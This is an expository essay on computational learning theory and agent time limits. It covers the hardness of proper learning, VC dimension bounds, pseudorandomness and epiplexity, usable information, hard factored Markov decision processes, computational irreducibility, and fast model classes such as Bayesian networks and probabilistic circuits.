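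If a valid colouring exists, three terms fit all these examples. The red term requires a 1 for every point that is not red, and the other two terms follow the same pattern. The example for a red point satisfies the red term, because its only 0 belongs to a red point. The example for a line satisfies no term, because the line's ends have different colours and each term therefore requires a 1 for at least one of them. Conversely, any three terms that fit the examples yield a valid colouring. So one can give a proper learner these examples and set the allowed error too low for even one mistake. If the learner succeeds, it has solved the puzzle. An efficient proper learner therefore exists only if fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. Theorists write this condition as RP = NP and generally believe it is false.

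Lecture notes from Hebrew University give the way out. "Or" distributes over "and", so

(a and b) or (c and d) = (a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d).

In the same way, we can convert three terms into a list of *clauses*, each joining at most three literals with "or". A list of such clauses that must all hold is a *3-CNF* formula (CNF stands for conjunctive normal form). To learn one, an algorithm can treat every possible clause as a feature and use the crossing-out method from before. It starts with all the clauses and deletes each one that an example labelled 1 violates.

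With 20 variables there are 40 literals, which form 40 clauses with one literal, 760 with two and 9,120 with three. These 9,920 clauses contain 28,920 literals in total. A three-term formula contains at most 60 literals, so the learner's starting formula can take about 480 times as long to check.

Training removes many of the clauses. Suppose the target has three terms of five literals each, and all 15 literals involve different variables. After enough varied examples, the remaining clauses are the 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 that contain one literal from each term. With three literals per clause, the learned formula has 375 literals, compared with 15 in the target. Both formulas give the same answers, but the learned one takes up to 25 times as long to evaluate.

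With 20 variables, neither delay matters on a modern processor. But the number of possible clauses grows with the cube of the number of variables. With 1,000 variables, there are 1.3 billion possible clauses, while three terms contain at most 3,000 literals. Evaluating either formula still takes polynomial time, so both satisfy the theory's requirement.

There is probably no fast, general way to learn the long form and then shorten it, either. If a fast method could turn the learned clauses into three terms that give nearly the same answers, the two steps together would be an efficient proper learner, which the colouring argument makes very unlikely.

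The longer form may also need more examples. The textbook chapter *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* makes this point about richer hypothesis classes in general. With 20 variables and the same ε and δ, the sample-size formula gives 1,411 examples for the three-term formulas, of which there are at most 3⁶⁰, and about 137,600 for the 2⁹⁹²⁰ lists of clauses. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. According to the University of Oxford notes, nobody has a substantial lower bound on the number of examples a polynomial-time learner needs here, so the longer form may need fewer extra examples than these numbers suggest.

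### How a time limit reduces the examples needed

A limit on running time also limits how complicated a function can be, and less complicated classes of functions can be learned from fewer examples.

For functions built from yes-or-no operations, we can bound the number of examples needed by counting the possible functions. Take a circuit with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 gates, each of which computes "and", "or" or "not". It takes about 24 bits to specify a gate's type and where its two inputs come from. There are then at most 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ such circuits, and about 333,000 examples are enough for 5% error. More generally, Servedio notes that a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn any circuit of polynomial size, though the only known method for the whole class takes exponential time.

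Counting the functions in a class doesn't work when they have real-valued parameters, such as the weights in a weighted sum of past positions, because there are infinitely many functions. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, replaces the count. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets.

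The functions that label the numbers in some interval 1 and all others 0 have VC dimension 2. They shatter any two numbers but no three, since an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. Functions that compare a weighted sum of d inputs with a threshold have VC dimension d + 1.

If the VC dimension is d, then for a fixed δ, on the order of (d/ε) × ln(1/ε) examples are enough, and in the worst case a learner needs on the order of d/ε. The lower limit arises because the inputs may come only from a shattered set of d points. Every labelling of these points is possible, so seeing the labels of half of them gives the learner no information about the labels of the other half.

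Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers*, linked this measure to running time. Consider a class in which k real parameters specify each function. Suppose a program takes the parameters and an input and computes the label in at most t steps. Each step is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, a comparison that decides which step comes next, or the output of the label. Then

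VC dimension ≤ 2k × (2t + log₂(8e)),

where e is about 2.718, so the last term is about 4.44.

The proof works by counting the labellings the class can produce. When v inputs are fixed and the parameters vary, the labels change only if the outcome of some comparison changes. Each comparison tests whether a polynomial in the parameters is positive, zero or negative. One arithmetic step can at most double the degree of the polynomials, so after t steps the degree is at most 2ᵗ. Each comparison splits the computation into two branches, so there are at most 2ᵗ different comparisons for each input. An older theorem by Warren limits how many sign combinations these polynomials in k variables can take. To shatter v inputs, the class must produce 2ᵛ labellings, so 2ᵛ cannot exceed this limit, and solving for v gives the bound.

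Suppose a car predicts that a pedestrian will step into the road if a weighted sum of four measurements exceeds a threshold. The four weights and the threshold are the five parameters. The program needs four multiplications, three additions, a subtraction, a comparison and an output, so t = 10. The bound is 2 × 5 × (20 + 4.44), or 244. The true VC dimension of this class is 5, so the bound is very loose here. But Goldberg and Jerrum also construct classes whose VC dimension grows in proportion to k × t, so a bound that depends only on k and t can be better by at most a constant factor.

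The bound depends on k as well as t, and limiting time alone would not keep the VC dimension small. A table of 10⁸ stored yes-or-no answers is quick to consult, but it can hold any pattern of answers, so its VC dimension is 10⁸. A time limit is enough if a program has to read all its parameters for every input, as most simple neural networks do. Each step reads at most two parameters, so k is at most 2t and the VC dimension is at most about 8t².

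The restriction to ordinary arithmetic is essential. Allow the program to compute a sine in one step, and consider the functions that give label 1 when sin(wx) ≥ 0. There is one parameter, w, and the program needs only a multiplication, a sine, a comparison and an output. Yet the VC dimension is infinite. To see why, take the inputs 2, 4, 8 and so on, and write w/π as a binary fraction. Multiplying by 2ⁱ moves the i-th binary digit to just before the point, where it determines whether the whole number of half-turns is odd or even, and with it the sign of the sine. A digit of 1 makes the sine negative, and a digit of 0 makes it positive. (A final extra 1 at the end of the fraction keeps the sine from being exactly zero.)

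The digits 1, 0, 1, followed by the extra 1, give the labels 0, 1, 0 on the inputs 2, 4, 8. They make w/π equal to 0.1011 in binary, or 0.6875. The three angles are then 1.375π, 2.75π and 5.5π, and their sines are negative, positive and negative, as required. A longer fraction can give any labelling of any number of such inputs. Goldberg and Jerrum's intuitive reading of their theorem is that the information a program can extract from a real number is proportional to the time it takes. A sine computed in one step breaks this rule because it can extract a digit from any position in the fraction.

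On a real computer, w has a limited number of digits. If it has 64 bits, there are at most 2⁶⁴ functions, so the VC dimension is at most 64, even with the sine. Counting bits also gives a tighter bound for large networks than the Goldberg–Jerrum formula does. A network with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has a VC dimension of at most 1.28 × 10¹¹, while the formula gives about 5 × 10²³ for the network's 1.6 × 10¹³ operations. Such networks also usually compute exponentials, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem describes how the need for examples grows, but it is a poor way to estimate how much data a particular robot needs. Goldberg and Jerrum conclude that the real barrier to efficient learning is computation, not a lack of information.

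### A disputed proof about human-like AI

The distinction between finding a function and running it helps clarify what a much-discussed theorem is about. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that creating systems with human-like cognition is computationally intractable.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, restates and then criticises van Rooij and colleagues' argument that no tractable method solves a problem they call AI-by-Learning. In this problem, a learner receives samples of situations together with the behaviour a person shows in them. It must find a program, no longer than a given length K, that responds suitably to new situations. The program has to do only slightly better than random guessing. A random guess is suitable with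 probability |B_s|/|B|, where B is the set of all behaviours and B_s is the set of suitable ones in situation s. The program's probability of a suitable response must exceed this by a margin that shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard: telling from a distribution's samples whether a short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. If a fast learner worked on every distribution, one could distinguish the two cases by training it on the samples and testing the program it produces on fresh ones.

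The theorem therefore concerns training time. When perfect prediction is possible, an efficient program exists by definition, and the difficulty is finding it. Even if the proof were sound, it would not show that a program with human-like behaviour must be slow to run.

Guerzhoy argues that the proof doesn't establish the claim about training either. The hard problem allows any distribution from which a fast program can draw samples. Human behaviour is one particular, highly structured distribution. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and natural images have regularities that random pixels lack. A learner might succeed on human behaviour and fail on the artificial distributions that make the general problem hard.

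To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in it with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection for testing image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that learning to label these photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it years ago. A similar substitution would "prove" that no machine can feasibly learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

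This objection seems right. The theorem then shows only that some functions are fast to run but infeasible to learn, which pseudorandom functions had already shown. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, states the result with the proviso "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That proviso makes the theorem much easier to defend, but the theorem then no longer supports a conclusion about human-like AI, because engineers do make assumptions when they choose network designs that suit the data, as they did for images.

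One could try to repair the proof by noting that people sometimes carry out algorithms whose results are hard to predict, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. Guerzhoy replies that people do such work with pen and paper, and that the learning problem may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps. Without those steps, the problem may be hard but no longer natural. He doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and the exchange doesn't show it either. The exchange also doesn't address speed, since a learning method could find a program that behaves just as a person would but takes an hour to produce each response.

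## Environments that no fast function predicts or controls well

Pseudorandom functions are fast to compute for anyone who has the key, so the difficulty is in learning them. In some other environments, even unlimited training would not help, because no function that runs fast enough predicts or acts well.

### A sequence that looks random to a fast predictor

Suppose a machine picks a random 128-bit seed every morning and stretches it into a million bits with a secure pseudorandom generator. An agent has to predict each bit before seeing it, and may know everything about the generator except the seed. Because the seed changes daily, the agent can't learn it in training and has to work it out from the bits as they arrive.

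*Shannon entropy*, the standard measure of information, is the average of log₂(1/P(x)) over the outcomes x, where P(x) is the probability of x. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. There are only 2¹²⁸ seeds, so the sequence has an entropy of at most 128 bits, however long it is.

A predictor with unlimited time could run the generator on every seed and discard the seeds whose output didn't match the bits seen so far. After 148 bits, the chance that any wrong seed was left would be about one in a million, so the predictor would almost certainly get the remaining 999,852 bits right. It would make about 64 mistakes in total. A fast predictor makes about 500,000, the same as on coin flips. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that no polynomial-time predictor can guess the next bit of a secure generator's output noticeably more often than chance.

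The machine computes quickly, and so would a predictor that had the seed. But the agent would have to search for the seed while the bits keep arriving.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Shannon entropy doesn't account for the time a predictor needs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures that do. Both are based on a *two-part code*, in which the sender first transmits a program that assigns a probability to every possible data set, and then transmits the data. With a suitable encoding, data that the program assigns probability p take about log₂(1/p) bits.

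Suppose we have a million independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability 90%. A program that treats them as fair coin flips might be 100 bits long, and encoding the data with it would take a million bits. A program that uses the 90% probability might be 300 bits long, but encoding the data with it would take about 469,000 bits, so the extra 200 bits of program save about 531,000 bits of data.

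Finzi and colleagues allow only programs that can compute the probability of any n-bit string, and draw samples, within T(n) steps. Let P* be the permitted program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

where X is the random data, |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the data. The *time-bounded entropy* H_T(X) is the second term for P*, the part of the data that still looks random. The *epiplexity* S_T(X) is the length of P*, the amount of structure that a program with this much time can put to use. In the example, the time-bounded entropy is 469,000 bits and the epiplexity 300.

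For a secure generator, Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy is almost the full length of the output. A fast program P saves t bits on an n-bit sequence if it encodes the sequence in at most n − t bits. The probabilities P assigns add up to at most 1, so it can save t bits on at most one in 2ᵗ of all sequences. Checking whether P saves t bits is a fast test, so the probability of passing is at most ε higher for generated sequences than for coin flips, where ε is the small advantage the generator's security allows any fast test. Adding up over all t gives an average saving of at most 1 + nε bits. For a million-bit output and an ε of one billionth, that is 1.001 bits. The epiplexity is close to constant, because making the program longer would add more bits than it saves.

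Like the hardness results for learning, the proof assumes that secure generators exist, which no one has proved. It also sets no limit for any particular seed length, which is true of any result about polynomial time.

### Experiments with cellular automata and chaos

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate the two quantities by training transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. To estimate the length of the program, they train a second network on samples from the first and count the bits needed to specify those samples to someone who has the second network as it stands at that point in training. Counting every stored weight would overstate the length.

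They tested elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. The networks, which had up to nine layers, received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The estimates are for 100 million predicted cells.

Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left neighbour. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out and the pattern has moved 48 places to the right. The networks learned this almost at once, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were low. Under rule 30, a cell changes to the opposite of its left neighbour if the cell or its right neighbour is 1, and otherwise copies the left neighbour. The networks made no progress on this rule, so time-bounded entropy was maximal and epiplexity was zero. On rule 54, the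 networks kept improving slowly, which gave medium time-bounded entropy and high epiplexity.

A fast program can still predict rule 30 over these 48 steps by applying the rule directly. This takes 48 × 64 = 3,072 look-ups, which an ordinary computer finishes in microseconds. The networks that failed had to produce the answer in a few layers, too few to carry out 48 steps one after another. In other experiments, the networks did learn to predict the same rule over 4 or 8 steps.

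Prediction gets much harder when part of the state is hidden. Finzi and colleagues hid the first h cells of a 32-cell row, with h from 0 to 5, and had networks predict the row after 4 steps of rule 30. The networks eventually predicted as well as possible, but the computation they needed to do so grew exponentially with h. This is consistent with a strategy of trying all 2ʰ ways to fill in the hidden cells and dropping those that the result contradicts.

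Working backwards is also hard. The networks fell short of the best possible accuracy when they had to infer the row from 8 steps earlier. Finzi and colleagues prove a related result for *one-way permutations*, functions that map each input to a different output and are fast to compute but infeasible to reverse. Although the output determines the input, a polynomial-time predictor that sees the output still faces uncertainty about the input, and for inputs of n bits this entropy grows faster than any multiple of log n. An agent that has to infer hidden causes from visible effects may face this kind of problem.

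Their chaotic example is the Lorenz system, three equations that grew out of a model of air convection. A small difference in the starting state grows by a factor of about 2.7 every *Lyapunov time*. The task was to predict the state 30 Lyapunov times ahead, after such a difference has grown about 10¹³-fold. A network given the starting state had almost the same loss as one trained without it. But it did learn the system's long-run distribution, which is how often the system visits each part of a butterfly-shaped region.

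Measurement precision limits forecasts of chaotic systems, as does running time. When small differences in the starting state grow 10¹³-fold, a forecast loses about 43 bits of precision, so forecasting to 10 bits requires roughly 53 bits about the starting state in the direction where differences grow fastest. If the agent's sensors supply only 10, no amount of computation will recover the other 43. The agent can still learn the probabilities of different outcomes, which are enough for many decisions.

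### Usable information

An earlier measure, from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), fits the agent's deadline more directly. The paper starts with the example of intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, but an eavesdropper who can't decrypt them learns nothing.

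They fix a set V of permitted predictors. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average of log₂(1/probability given to the true Y) that any predictor in V achieves when it sees X, and H_V(Y) the lowest when it sees nothing. The *usable information* in X about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains all functions, I_V equals Shannon's mutual information. For an agent with a deadline, V can be the set of predictors that finish before the deadline, and I_V measures how much an observation can improve the agent's predictions.

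Suppose two sensors each read 0 or 1 at random, and an alarm sounds when they disagree. Together the readings determine the alarm, so they contain 1 bit of information about it. But suppose V contains only logistic regressions, which use a fixed S-shaped curve to turn a weighted sum of the readings into a probability. Then the usable information is zero, because no choice of weights gives a lower average log₂(1/probability) than always forecasting 50%. Adding a third input that is 1 when the sensors disagree raises the usable information to 1 bit.

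In Shannon's theory, processing a signal can't add information to it. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that usable information can increase without violating this, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. Decryption is the extreme case. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a network's internal representation may hold much information in a form too tangled for the next stage to use.

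Finzi and colleagues object that Xu and colleagues limit only the time for using a predictor and not the time for finding it, so the best predictor in V may be one that no feasible training would reach. In their own estimates, Finzi and colleagues put a single limit on the total computation for both. They count about 6ND operations to train a network of N parameters on D tokens, and 2N for each token it later predicts. If it predicts as many tokens as it trained on, training takes three quarters of the operations. A single limit suits their purpose of comparing training data. Xu and colleagues' measure is better for an agent whose designers can train it for weeks but which must answer in 20 ms, because training and use then need separate limits.

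### Decision problems without a fast policy

It can also be impossible for any fast function to choose actions well, even if the agent sees the complete state of the world and knows its rules. Allender, Arora and colleagues prove this for *factored* Markov decision processes in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*. A state in such a process is a list of n bits, and the next value of each bit depends only on the action and a small, fixed number of current bits. With 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ states, too many to list. But if each bit depends on five bits and on a choice between two actions, how the world changes can be described with 6,400 probabilities, 64 for each bit.

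Allender and colleagues show that if *PSPACE is not contained in P/poly*, some worlds with such a description have no fast optimal policy. Researchers already knew that computing an optimal policy from the description is hard, but every such world could still have had a fast optimal policy that a long enough training run might find.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input's size, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. P/poly is the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve, with a separate circuit for each input size. Complexity theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that some problems in PSPACE are outside P/poly. This assumption is weaker than the common belief, also unproven, that some problems in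 NP have no polynomial-size circuits.

Under this assumption, small circuits perform very poorly in some family of factored worlds, even though the reward is a simple linear function of the state. For any polynomials s(n) and a(n), there are infinitely many n for which no circuit of size s(n) computes a policy that earns more than 1/a(n) of the best possible reward. A polynomial-size circuit can compute any polynomial-time policy with polynomially many stored parameters, so the theorem covers all the usual kinds of neural networks, however long they are trained.

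The proof uses a conversation between two parties called Arthur and Merlin. Merlin has unlimited computing power and wants to convince Arthur of a claim, such as "the first player can force a win from this Hex position". Arthur has only polynomial time, but he can flip coins to choose his questions. If the claim is true, Merlin can always convince Arthur. If it is false, Merlin convinces him with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ, however he answers, where m is the length of the claim in bits. Two papers from 1992 showed that every problem in PSPACE has such a conversation.

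Allender and colleagues make Arthur the environment and Merlin the agent. The state is the entire contents of Arthur's memory. At each step Arthur computes, flips a coin, or receives a bit from Merlin, which is the agent's action. In a simple computer, each memory cell changes according to a few neighbouring cells, so the environment is factored. The agent's total reward is 1 if Arthur accepts the claim and 0 if he rejects it.

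Suppose a small circuit could earn at least 1% of the best possible reward. We could then decide any Hex position by running the conversation 100 times, with the circuit as Merlin, and answering "yes" if Arthur accepts at least once. If the claim is true, Arthur accepts each run with a probability of at least 1%, so he rejects all 100 with a probability of at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the claim is false and 50 bits long, the chance that he accepts any run is at most 100 × 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹³. Repeating the whole procedure makes errors rare, and a standard argument replaces the coin flips with fixed choices. This would give a small circuit that decides Hex positions, contradicting the assumption that none exists.

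As with the generator, each step of this world takes very little computation. Merlin's task is hard because how good each answer is depends on all the questions that may follow.

### How much this matters in practice

The theorem is about artificial worlds that work like a computer checking a proof, unlike everyday settings such as a kitchen. It describes growth, so it doesn't establish any particular size at which fast policies fail. Allender and colleagues say they can choose the problem so that every small circuit does badly on a non-negligible fraction of states. In complexity theory, though, a non-negligible fraction can still be small, and the states are still those of the artificial world. The theorem refutes the idea that a simple description of the world guarantees a fast, good policy, but it gives no reason to expect failure in any particular task.

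Nearly optimal behaviour could be easy even where optimal behaviour is hard. In the Arthur–Merlin worlds both are equally hard, partly because the reward is all or nothing, whereas a robot that puts nine of ten cups in the basket has done most of its job. Chess is a more natural test. Finzi and colleagues note that a short program can play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, beat the best earlier programs with a network of tens of millions of parameters and a limited search. Nobody knows how far its play is from perfect, but it is good enough for almost any purpose.

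Much of what a fast predictor misses is of no use to the agent. Finzi and colleagues estimated that over 99% of the information in one collection of small images was random to their networks. Most of this was the exact values of pixels, and a self-driving car can avoid a pedestrian without knowing those.

Finally, a predictor can follow large patterns and skip the details. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Under these rules, a group of five live cells called a *glider* moves one cell diagonally every four generations. Simulating a lone glider for 4,000 generations on a 2,000-by-2,000 grid takes 16 billion cell updates if every cell is updated each generation. Someone who recognises the glider can find its final position by moving it 1,000 cells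 along the diagonal.

Such shortcuts make the predictor longer, since it has to recognise many patterns and predict the results of their collisions. Finzi and colleagues tested for this tradeoff in rule 54, which also produces gliders. Some networks had to predict the row 64 steps ahead directly, while others first wrote out the intermediate rows, one for every 4 steps. With little computation, the direct networks gave the shorter two-part code, and their epiplexity at first rose as computation increased. Beyond a threshold, the step-by-step networks suddenly gave the shorter code, with much lower epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues think the direct networks probably learned about gliders and collisions, a faster method that needs a longer program, while the step-by-step networks learned the short rule and applied it repeatedly.

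Environments differ in whether they have patterns that a fast program could find. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator has tiny epiplexity, meaning that it has no such patterns. The Game of Life has some, such as gliders, but people have also built working computers in it, and there is no reason to expect a shortcut for predicting everything a computer does.

### Computational irreducibility

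Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no method can find its outcome with substantially less computation than running it step by step. Rule 15 is reducible because a single shift gives the same result as 48 steps. Wolfram claims that irreducibility is common even among very simple rules, and rule 30 is a popular candidate.

Mathematicians have proved that some computations can be shortened only so far. Hartmanis and Stearns showed in 1965 that a computer can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time, so it can solve some problems in n³ steps but not in n². But they constructed these problems specifically for the proof. The irreducibility of a simple rule such as rule 30 is a conjecture, as is the claim that irreducibility is common in nature.

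In the Wolfram Institute's *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, Wolfram gets some definite results by examining all the smallest *Turing machines*, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Each machine starts with a binary number on its tape and stops when its head moves past the right-hand end. Of the 4,096 machines with two internal states and two symbols, 2,017 stop on every input, and together these compute 189 different functions. For 105 of those functions, only one machine of this size computes the function, so no faster machine of the same size exists. The eight hardest functions take on the order of 2n² steps for an n-digit input, or about 200 steps for ten digits.

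A function can be easy to compute even if some machines compute it slowly. For example, 299 machines compute the function that returns its input unchanged. Some stop after a single step, while others count through the binary numbers first and take up to 2ⁿ⁺² − 3 steps on an n-digit input, or 4,093 steps for ten digits.

Wolfram describes such findings as proofs of restricted forms of irreducibility. The restriction is severe because the findings don't cover larger machines, which may be faster and can store the answers for any finite number of inputs in a table. The head also moves only one cell per step, so some of the 2n² steps may only move it into position, which a computer with ordinary memory would not need to do.

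Even a fully irreducible process may be predictable in time if the agent's computer can simulate it faster than it unfolds. A computer that simulates the process 1,000 times faster can forecast the next second in a millisecond without any shortcut. Irreducibility prevents useful forecasts when the computer can't get ahead of the process, as when a drone would have to simulate every molecule of the air around it. Even a fast computer can be too slow when part of the starting state is hidden. If 60 bits of that state are unknown and the agent has no better method than trying every possibility, each forecast takes up to about 10¹⁸ simulations.

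## Model classes that guarantee a fast answer

A designer who can't risk a late answer can choose a hypothesis class in which every function is fast. The agent will meet its deadline whichever function training picks. The drawback is *approximation error*, the error that remains because no function in the class fits the truth exactly. More data and longer training don't reduce this error.

### Weighted sums and shallow trees

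A weighted sum of d inputs takes d multiplications and about as many additions, whatever the weights. With 1,000 inputs, a processor that performs a billion operations a second needs about 2 µs. A car that records a pedestrian's position once a second can use such a sum to predict the next position as twice the current one minus the previous one. This is exact for someone who walks in a straight line at a steady speed. If someone walking at 1.4 metres a second stops at the last observation, the prediction is 1.4 metres off.

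Weighted sums also can't represent the earlier alarm, which sounds when two sensors disagree. If all four pairs of readings are equally likely, the best rule that compares a weighted sum with a threshold is right 75% of the time.

A *decision tree* checks one feature of the input at a time, such as whether the pedestrian is within a metre of the kerb, and the result determines which feature it checks next. A tree with a depth limit of 20 can distinguish over a million cases, but it never makes more than 20 checks. Two checks are enough for the alarm, but 20 are too few to tell whether an odd number of 21 switches are on. At least one switch remains unread, and flipping it would change the correct answer. If the switches are set at random, every tree of depth 20 is right exactly half the time.

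### Bayesian networks and treewidth

An agent often needs the probability of one thing given whatever it happens to have observed, while much else stays hidden. A *Bayesian network* is a model for such questions. It has an arrow to each variable from the variables that directly influence it, called its parents, and a table with the variable's probability for every combination of the parents' values. The probability of a complete set of values is a product with one entry from each table:

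P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

This takes only n look-ups when every variable has a known value. But a question about one variable leaves the others unspecified, so the direct method adds up the product over all their possible values. With 50 yes-or-no variables, the sum has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, terms. At 50 multiplications per term, a processor that performs a billion operations a second would need about 1.8 years to answer each question.

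Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that answering such questions is NP-hard, so no method is fast on every network unless P = NP. A simple proof starts from a 3-CNF formula, the list of clauses described earlier. Each variable of the formula becomes a fair coin flip in the network, and each clause becomes a variable that is 1 if at least one of its literals holds. A chain of variables checks the clauses one after another, so that the last variable is 1 exactly when every clause holds. The probability that it is 1 equals the share of coin-flip outcomes that satisfy the formula, so computing it also decides whether any outcome does, which is one of the hardest problems in NP. The network is small, and no variable in it has more than three parents.

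Approximate answers can also be hard to compute. A program can draw random samples from the network and count how often the last variable is 1, but this won't distinguish a probability of 0 from one of 2⁻⁵⁰. When the agent has observed something rare, almost every sample contradicts the observation and is useless. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard to approximate probabilities given observations even to within a fixed error just below 1/2, which is barely better than always answering 1/2.

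Some networks allow a much faster calculation. In a chain where a influences b and b influences c, the program can add up over a first:

P(c) = Σ_b P(c | b) × [Σ_a P(b | a) × P(a)].

The inner sum gives a table with one entry for each value of b, so the rest of the calculation doesn't involve a. A chain of 50 yes-or-no variables takes 49 such steps with four multiplications each, or 196 in all.

The same method works on any network. To remove a variable, the program multiplies all the tables that include it, sums over its values, and stores the result as a new table over the other variables in those tables. The *treewidth* is the number of variables in the largest new table when the variables are removed in the best possible order. A chain has treewidth 1. In a network of n yes-or-no variables with treewidth w, the program handles about n tables with at most 2ʷ⁺¹ entries each. With 50 variables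 and treewidth 5, that is 50 tables of 64 entries. An ordinary processor can process these 3,200 entries, which replace a sum of 10¹⁵ terms, in microseconds.

Computation time still grows exponentially with treewidth. At treewidth 30, a single table can have 2 billion entries. A model of a 100-by-100 image in which each pixel depends directly on its neighbours has a treewidth of at least 100. Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag showed in 2010 that no general method is likely to avoid this growth. Their proof assumes the *exponential time hypothesis*, the unproved claim that deciding whether a 3-CNF formula can be satisfied takes exponential time.

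In a simple case, we can calculate exactly how much accuracy a treewidth limit loses. Suppose 50 variables behave like coin flips, except that the number of 1s is always even. Any 49 of them are then independent. A network of treewidth 5 can capture only dependencies within groups of six, and no group of six has any, so the best such network treats all 50 variables as independent coin flips. Any 49 of the values determine the last one, but the network still gives it a probability of 50%. The designer can fix this by adding variables that record whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The enlarged network represents the distribution exactly and has treewidth 2.

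C. K. Chow and C. N. Liu published a fast method in 1968 for finding the best network of treewidth 1. It links the pairs of variables that carry the most information about each other, without forming a loop. For higher treewidth limits, finding the best network is NP-hard. An exact algorithm that Janne Korhonen and Pekka Parviainen published in 2013 takes time that grows as 3ⁿ for n variables, and 3⁵⁰ is about 7 × 10²³. Engineers therefore use faster searches, but if a search misses the best network, the agent's predictions are less accurate.

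### Probabilistic circuits

A *probabilistic circuit* represents a distribution as a calculation that combines simple distributions over single variables using sums and products. A product node multiplies its inputs, and a sum node takes their weighted average. Each evaluation uses every connection once, so a circuit with a million connections takes about a million multiplications and a million additions, or roughly 2 milliseconds at a billion operations a second.

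Two conditions make it possible to ignore unobserved variables without extra work. *Decomposability* requires the inputs to each product to concern different variables. *Smoothness* requires the inputs to each sum to concern the same variables. To add up over a hidden variable, the program then only has to replace that variable's starting distributions with 1 and run the calculation as usual. This works because, for separate variables x and y,

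Σ_x Σ_y f(x) × g(y) = [Σ_x f(x)] × [Σ_y g(y)].

If f and g both depended on x, the step would fail. For example, let f(x) = x and g(x) = 1 − x, where x is 0 or 1. Their product is always 0, so the products sum to 0. But each function sums to 1 over the two values of x, so multiplying the sums would give 1.

Suppose 30% of pedestrians at a crossing are in a hurry. Of these, 20% look at the car and 60% step into the road, independently of each other. Of the rest, 90% look and 10% step out. The circuit has one product for each kind of pedestrian and one sum that joins them. With looking left open, the probability of stepping out is

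0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25.

One pass through the circuit gives the probability that a pedestrian doesn't look and steps out, which is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.151. A second pass gives the probability of not looking, which is 0.31. The probability that a pedestrian who hasn't looked steps out is therefore 0.151/0.31, or about 49%.

Finding the most probable combination of values requires a third condition, *determinism*: for every complete set of values, at most one input to each sum can be above zero. The program can then replace each sum with a maximum and find the best combination in one pass. The crossing circuit violates this condition because both kinds of pedestrian can step out.

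A program can convert any network of low treewidth into a circuit of similar size. Adnan Darwiche showed that circuits can also stay small for some networks of high treewidth, because they can skip zeros and reuse repeated entries in the tables. But smooth and decomposable circuits can't represent every distribution compactly. James Martens and Venkatesh Medabalimi proved this in 2014, without relying on any unproved assumption, using a random choice among the road plans that connect n towns without loops. Any smooth and decomposable circuit for this distribution grows exponentially with n. Other methods can still quickly calculate the chance that a given road is in the plan, so smoothness and decomposability are sufficient for fast answers but exclude some distributions for which fast answers are possible.

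For a long time, probabilistic circuits gave real photographs much lower probabilities than neural networks did. Anji Liu, Honghua Zhang and Guy Van den Broeck narrowed the gap in 2022 by using a neural network to guide the circuit's training.

### Neural networks with a fixed number of layers

The layers of a neural network run one after another, but a processor can do most of the work within each layer in parallel. A 32-layer network therefore takes the same number of serial steps, up to a constant factor, for easy and hard inputs. Some networks can stop after fewer layers, but a guaranteed time limit must still allow for running all of them.

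In a transformer, each layer uses *attention* to update every token with a weighted average over the other tokens. Attention compares every pair of tokens, so n tokens take n² comparisons. A longer input therefore needs more computation, but not more layers. Transformers suit graphics processors, which do many calculations at once, because few of the calculations have to wait for others to finish.

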